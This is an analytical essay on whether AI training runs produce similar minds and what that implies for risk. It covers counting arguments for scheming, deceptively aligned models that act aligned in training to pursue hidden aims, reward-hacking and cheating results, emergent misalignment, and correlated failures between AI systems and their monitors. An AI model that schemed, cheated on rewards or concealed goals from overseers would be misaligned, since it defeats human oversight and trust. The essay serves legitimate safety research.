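The idea of a very wide range of possible AI minds comes from the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Bostrom treats intelligence and final goals (what an agent wants for its own sake) as independent, so that in principle more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. A superintelligent machine could, for example, care only about calculating digits of pi. The thesis is about which combinations are possible, not how likely they are.

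The argument from low variation accepts the thesis and continues like this:

1. Developers make advanced AI by training pretrained language models further.
2. Further training from the same model gives similar results each time.
3. The minds that developers are likely to build therefore fill a small part of the possible ones.
4. Counting the dangerous minds among the possible ones therefore says little about the risk.

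According to the critical essay *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold the opposing view that AIs trained with methods like today's will be fundamentally alien, with preferences very different from those of humans. Similar results across runs are compatible with this view, because repeated training could produce the same alien preferences every time.

The premise about pretrained models fits current assistants but may not fit every future system. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, point out that reinforcement learning has taken networks from random weights to superhuman play in chess and Go without using human games. Results from fine-tuned language models would be weak evidence about a general system built that way.

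### Whether runs that behave alike have the same goals

Repeated runs agree more closely on test scores than on habits such as answer length. But the argument is about what a system is trying to achieve, and even perfect agreement on both scores and habits would not establish that. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that two networks can perform equally well on their training data while computing their answers in essentially different ways, and then behave differently on new inputs.

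*How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) gives an example from the video game CoinRun. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the edge of the screen, and the agent learned to go right rather than to the coin. Both habits earn the same reward in those levels. Ten trained agents could all finish every level, and researchers would have to move the coin to tell which habit each had learned.

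Hubinger, an alignment researcher, is mainly concerned with a harder case, the deceptively aligned model, or schemer. Such a model behaves well in training because it is trying to look aligned so that it can pursue some other aim later. During training, it would act just like a model that had the intended goal. If both would produce the same test results, then ten matching runs are equally probable under either explanation and don't change the odds between them.

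He then asks how much the outcome of training depends on the path it takes. With high path dependence, separate runs can end in very different models because of what each happened to learn early on. With low path dependence, similar training processes converge on essentially the same simple solution. His evidence for high path dependence includes the BERT runs that scored alike but handled unfamiliar sentences differently, and reinforcement learning setups that succeed in some runs and fail in others. For low path dependence, he cites grokking, where a network trained on arithmetic goes a long time without generalising and then settles on the exact algorithm. He also cites Mingard and colleagues, who found that gradient descent reaches a given solution about as often as randomly drawing starting weights does, counting only the draws that fit the training data.

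Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence, yet he still called deceptive alignment the default outcome of machine learning. All runs could converge on the same deceptive solution, so low variation would support his view of how training works without making his conclusion about deception less likely. However, none of his examples involves reinforcement learning on a modern language model, and the random draws in Mingard and colleagues' work are a poor comparison for a run that starts from a pretrained network.

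A follow-up, *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, separates several properties that the term "path dependence" had combined. One is variation between runs with different seeds. Another is sensitivity to small changes in the setup, such as the differences between two companies that train similar models with their own software. A recipe could produce similar models across seeds but different ones after small setup changes, and an experiment that varies only the seed wouldn't detect that sensitivity.

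Agreement between fine-tuning runs could even be a sign of high path dependence over the whole training pipeline. Suppose chance determines some trait during pretraining, and later training can't change it. Every model fine-tuned from that base will then share the trait, but a second pretraining run might have produced a different one.

The follow-up also explains that with low path dependence, developers could expect consistent results across companies, but a safety check halfway through training would be less reliable, because later training might replace whatever the check had found. With high path dependence, early checks and corrections would be more likely to last, but small differences between companies could matter a great deal. The post leaves open whether consistency between runs trades off against consistency over time.

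### Why seeds say little about other base models

Researchers need evidence from more than one starting model to generalize to all the models that developers are likely to build. Suppose a trait has a variance of 100 between base models, 25 between recipes and 1 between seeds, so the standard deviations are 10, 5 and 1. The table shows how well different experiments would estimate the trait's average across base models and recipes, assuming the three effects are independent and add up.

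| Experiment | Variance of the estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 100 + 25 + 1 = 126 | 11.2 |
| Ten seeds of one recipe on one base | 100 + 25 + 0.1 = 125.1 | 11.2 |
| Ten recipes on one base, one run each | 100 + 2.5 + 0.1 = 102.6 | 10.1 |
| One recipe on ten bases, one run each | 10 + 25 + 0.1 = 35.1 | 5.9 |
| Ten bases, each with a different recipe | 10 + 2.5 + 0.1 = 12.6 | 3.5 |

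Ten runs of one recipe on one base give a hardly better estimate of the average across bases and recipes than a single run does. The spread between them implies a standard error of about 0.3, which is right for the average of that recipe on that base but about 35 times too small for that broader average.

The mistake matters most for extreme cases. Suppose the trait becomes dangerous at 25 points above the average, and the ten runs happen to come from an average base and recipe. If the trait is normally distributed across all models, about 1.3% of them would be dangerous. But the spread between seeds would put a dangerous model 25 standard deviations above the average, which would make it seem practically impossible.

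These variances are invented, and nobody has published good measurements of the real ones for a trait like deceptiveness. The average misalignment scores from the four Olmo runs by Golechha and colleagues give a very rough estimate, with a variance of about 2 between seeds and about 14 between the two models. But an estimate from two models can be badly wrong, and both models came from the same developer, so the variation between developers could be larger.

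The table also assumes that a recipe has the same effect on every base model, which the random-reward experiments by Shao and colleagues contradict. A fuller calculation would include a variance for each combination of base model and recipe, and running more seeds would not reduce it.

### Similarity between pretraining runs and between developers

The argument would be much stronger if pretraining produced nearly the same base model every time, because the variance between bases would then be small. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) tested this with small models from the Pythia family, using five pretraining seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. At many points in training, they measured the average KL divergence between the next-token predictions of models trained from different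 seeds.

| Training steps | What happened to models with different seeds |
|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Little change, because all predictions were close to uniform |
| 16 to 256 | They became much more alike as they learned how common each word is |
| 256 to 2,000 | They moved sharply apart as they began to use context |
| After 2,000 | The larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest hardly did |

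The models improved throughout, even while their predictions were becoming less similar, so better models are not always more alike. For example, suppose three possible next words have true probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%, and two models both start by giving each word a third. One model then changes its probabilities to 60%, 30% and 10%, and the other to 60%, 10% and 30%. Each model's divergence from the truth falls from 0.15 to 0.06, but their divergence from each other rises from 0 to 0.22.

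The larger models converged faster late in training, which favours the argument from low variation because current systems are far larger than any of these. The results for rare words count against it, since runs with different seeds ended up further apart on those words than they had been before training. Averages over ordinary text are poor evidence about rare situations, where a dangerous difference would be easiest to miss, although results for rare words may not carry over to rare decisions.

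Fehlauer and colleagues compared only seeds within one family, partly because their measure doesn't work for models that split text into different tokens. Other research has compared models from different companies. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected about 26,000 requests from real users that each have many good answers. Individual models repeated themselves, and models from different developers gave very similar answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had four options, models choosing among the wrong ones at random would agree a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their architectures and developers differed.

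Developers train on much of the same web text, and some train on the outputs of other companies' models, so it isn't surprising that their models produce similar outputs. This similarity is good evidence that models from different developers vary less than they would if each developer had started from unrelated data. It is weaker evidence about the models' goals, because two models can use the same metaphor and still respond differently when a user tells them to stop working. Models may also share errors because a test question has a plausible wrong option or a mistake in its answer key.

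Starting models differed much more in whether they learned to cheat, which is more relevant to risk. In experiments by Khalifa and colleagues and by Golechha and colleagues, the same training taught some models to cheat and not others. Models from different developers can write alike and still respond very differently to the same reward.

### Post-training as selection among characters

Marks, Lindsey and Olah, researchers at Anthropic, offer an explanation of why the range might be narrow. In their persona selection model, a language model learns in pretraining to predict text by people and about fictional characters, so it learns to simulate many characters, or personas. When it answers a user, it simulates a character called the Assistant. Formally, pretraining supplies a probability distribution over what the Assistant is like, and post-training updates that distribution. Each training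 example makes characters who would have given that response more probable and the others less probable.

The calculation has the same form as Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian reading of the KL penalty. Suppose the base model gives three possible Assistants the probabilities in the table, and a developer trains the model on one example of insecure code that the user didn't ask for.

| Character | Probability before | Chance of writing the insecure code | Probability after |
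|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 90% | 1% | 28% |
| Sarcastic | 9% | 20% | 56% |
| Malicious | 1% | 50% | 16% |

The malicious character becomes 16 times as probable, which would explain why training on insecure code can cause emergent misalignment. If the user had explicitly asked for insecure code, all three characters might have written it with about the same probability, and the example would have barely changed how probable each character was. In experiments, asking for the insecure code in the training prompts prevented the misalignment.

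If the account is right, two runs with the same base model and data should end with the same distribution over characters, which is roughly what the argument from low variation requires. Base models trained on similar text should also start with similar characters. But the account gives no reason to expect the shared characters to be safe. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips", a goal familiar from writing about dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that post-training had rewarded that goal. They expect dangerous behaviour to come from recognisable traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, which are common in human writing.

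Marks and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question how much of an assistant's behaviour the Assistant character explains. Their post describes a range of views. At one end, the network is like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own. At the other, the network is an alien agent that plays the character for its own reasons and could stop doing so.

The evidence fits neither extreme well. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between a mathematics task and a request to help poison a city's water. It gave a probability of 88% to the outcome that led to the mathematics task and 1% to the other. Across many versions of the test, its base model usually gave each outcome about 50%. The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected the user's message, which wouldn't happen if the model were purely simulating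 the user. But most of the internal features that researchers can identify in a base model survive post-training. In one study, fewer than 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model.

The paper comes from a company that trains its assistants on this understanding, and much of its evidence comes from Claude. Results from several developers using the same post-training data would better test how similar the starting distributions are.

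### What counting possible minds can establish

In the report *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith gives two versions of the counting argument. In the strict version, a model that isn't a schemer needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward, while a schemer could have almost any long-term goal and still behave well in training to protect it. On this version, more of the models that earn high reward are schemers than non-schemers, so other things being equal, we should expect training to select a schemer. The hazy version is weaker, but Carlsmith finds it more convincing. It holds that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still earn high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is some reason training would avoid it.

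Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning falsely predicts that nearly every network should fail on new data. A network that learns a general rule has to behave in a specific way on new inputs, while one that only memorises its training data can do anything on them, so there are far more functions of the second kind.

They illustrate this with a network that learned to add four-digit numbers after training on 992 of the 100 million possible pairs of inputs. Almost every function that fits those 992 gets nearly all the others wrong, yet networks trained on this task do generalise. Networks can also represent the bad solutions. Goldstein and colleagues deliberately produced networks that fitted their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new examples, and found them close to the good solutions that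 normal training reaches.

In the comments on the essay, Hubinger and others defended a corrected count. Training adjusts a network's weights, so they counted settings of the weights rather than functions. A simple function corresponds to many more settings than a complicated one. Suppose ten functions fit the training data. One generalises and corresponds to 900 settings, while the other nine only memorise and correspond to ten settings each. Counting functions gives a 90% chance of memorising, but counting settings gives 9%. The corrected count predicts that networks generalise, so the addition example doesn't refute it.

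Whether it still predicts schemers is much less clear. One commenter argued that it does for a sufficiently capable planner, because such a system could have any goal and would still do what training rewards. The commenter accepted that deception takes extra computation, which counts somewhat against schemers. Another pointed out that placing the coin elsewhere in a couple of per cent of training episodes was enough to correct the CoinRun agent, although astronomically many strange rules would also have fitted those episodes.

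The result of a count depends on what one counts. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, in which the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of the inscribed equilateral triangle depends on how the chord is chosen. Choosing two random points on the circumference gives a probability of 1/3. Choosing a random point along a radius and drawing the chord through it at right angles to the radius gives 1/2, and choosing a random midpoint inside the circle gives 1/4. In a reply to a comment, the author adds that only a tiny fraction of the possible genomes for creatures at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce legs, yet evolution made legs common. The author still gives counting arguments some weight, but less the further they are from how developers train models.

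Repeated runs can replace some of this guesswork with observation. If each run were equally likely to generalise in either of two visibly different ways, the chance that ten runs would all match is 1 in 512. Ten matching runs are therefore strong evidence against even odds, at least for that base model and recipe. They aren't evidence against the corrected argument. Under that argument, training favours simple solutions, so every run may well find the same one. And if a schemer would behave like an honest model on all the tests, the ten runs could match even if each had a different hidden goal.

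Belrose and Pope would reject the idea of a hidden goal that behaviour never reveals. They regard talk of goals as a way to summarise patterns of behaviour, and doubt that training produces a separate component that could hold any goal. If they are right, two models that behave alike in every situation have the same goals in every sense that matters. But models that behave alike in tests may still differ in untested situations, and Belrose and Pope list how behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations among the open questions.

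In "Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom", Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Their criticism of the strict counting argument is convincing, but it doesn't justify a figure that low. Removing a reason to expect schemers leaves the probability unknown, and a very small number needs evidence that training works against scheming. Their reasons for thinking it does, such as a bias in networks towards functions that change gradually as their inputs change, take up only a few sentences.

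### What longer reinforcement learning might change

Even if pretraining largely fixes the result today, this may change. Marks and colleagues expect that a massive increase in post-training would make models less like their base models and give them more opportunity to develop aims that don't belong to any character. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary of their post, notes that post-training grew substantially in 2025 and that the company expects this to continue. A commenter on the post points to *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast in which reinforcement learning eventually uses more computing power than pretraining and begins to change the model's character.

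However, Marks and colleagues report that their account didn't seem to predict behaviour any worse during 2025. They describe this as an intuitive impression, which is weaker evidence than a measurement. They cite mixed evidence on how much post-training can add. In one study, language models struggled to learn new encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining data, but in another, small models learned to solve hard chess puzzles apparently from scratch.

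Longer runs could reach rarer behaviours, in proportion to the number of rollouts. Two runs as long as R1-Zero's are most likely to disagree on behaviours that the base model produces with a probability of about one in 7.7 million. For runs 100 times as long, that probability would be about one in 770 million. Reinforcement learning could then find behaviours too rare for anyone to find by sampling the base model, and some of them might earn a high reward.

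If pretraining had less influence on the result, runs wouldn't necessarily differ more from one another. When one solution earns much more reward than the others, longer training could bring every run to it, regardless of which solution the base model was most likely to produce. Runs with different seeds might then agree as closely as before, but because of the reward rather than pretraining. A developer who tracked only the variation between seeds would not notice this change. Comparing each run with its base model at several training lengths would show it more directly.

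### A narrow range around a bad outcome

Low variation would show at most that the AI minds likely to be built are similar. Similar minds could still be dangerous, and they would then share their failures. In seven of the ten *HackTrace* runs, the model learned to cheat, which is a fairly consistent but bad result.

Suppose the world relies on 100 AI systems, each with a 10% chance of being misaligned. The expected number of misaligned systems is ten whether or not their failures are correlated, but the risk depends on that correlation.

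| | Independent failures | Completely shared failures |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that no system is misaligned | 0.003% | 90% |
| Chance that all 100 are misaligned | practically zero | 10% |
| Chance that both a system and its AI monitor are misaligned | 1% | 10% |

If AI systems fail independently, some will almost certainly be misaligned, but most of the others could help detect and contain them. When failures are shared, the systems may all be sound, but if they aren't, none will be left to help. Checking one company's model with another's is also less useful if both have the same weakness, so the finding on correlated errors matters for safety as well as accuracy.

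Hubinger argues in *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* that if advanced systems are alike, whether the first one is aligned will probably determine, or at least strongly predict, whether later ones are. Getting the first system right would therefore be critical, even if progress were gradual. But this prediction depends on later developers changing little. Someone can fine-tune a well-behaved model into a misaligned one, as happened in the experiments with insecure code.

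The pretraining data that makes models similar could also make them all behave badly. According to Marks and colleagues, Tice and colleagues (2026) found that adding descriptions of malign AI behaviour to pretraining data made the finished assistant behave worse, while adding benign descriptions made it behave better. If developers all train on the same stories about treacherous machines, those stories could affect every model, though developers could also improve every model if they all added better examples.

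That possibility is part of the best defense of low variation. When systems are alike, researchers can learn about many of them from one careful study. In the variance example, a single run estimates the average across bases and recipes with a standard error of 11.2. If base models and recipes made no difference, the standard error would be 1, and a team could spend its whole budget examining one model in depth. Marks and colleagues are hopeful about such examinations because the Assistant seems to reuse internal representations that the network learned for human and fictional characters, and researchers have plenty of text for studying those representations.

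The saving is real only if the systems are alike in the trait under study, which researchers must first check on at least a few other base models, and if the study can find the flaw. If a model's flaw is hidden from a certain kind of test, that test will miss it in every similar model too, and the matching results will make the mistake look like a well-replicated finding.
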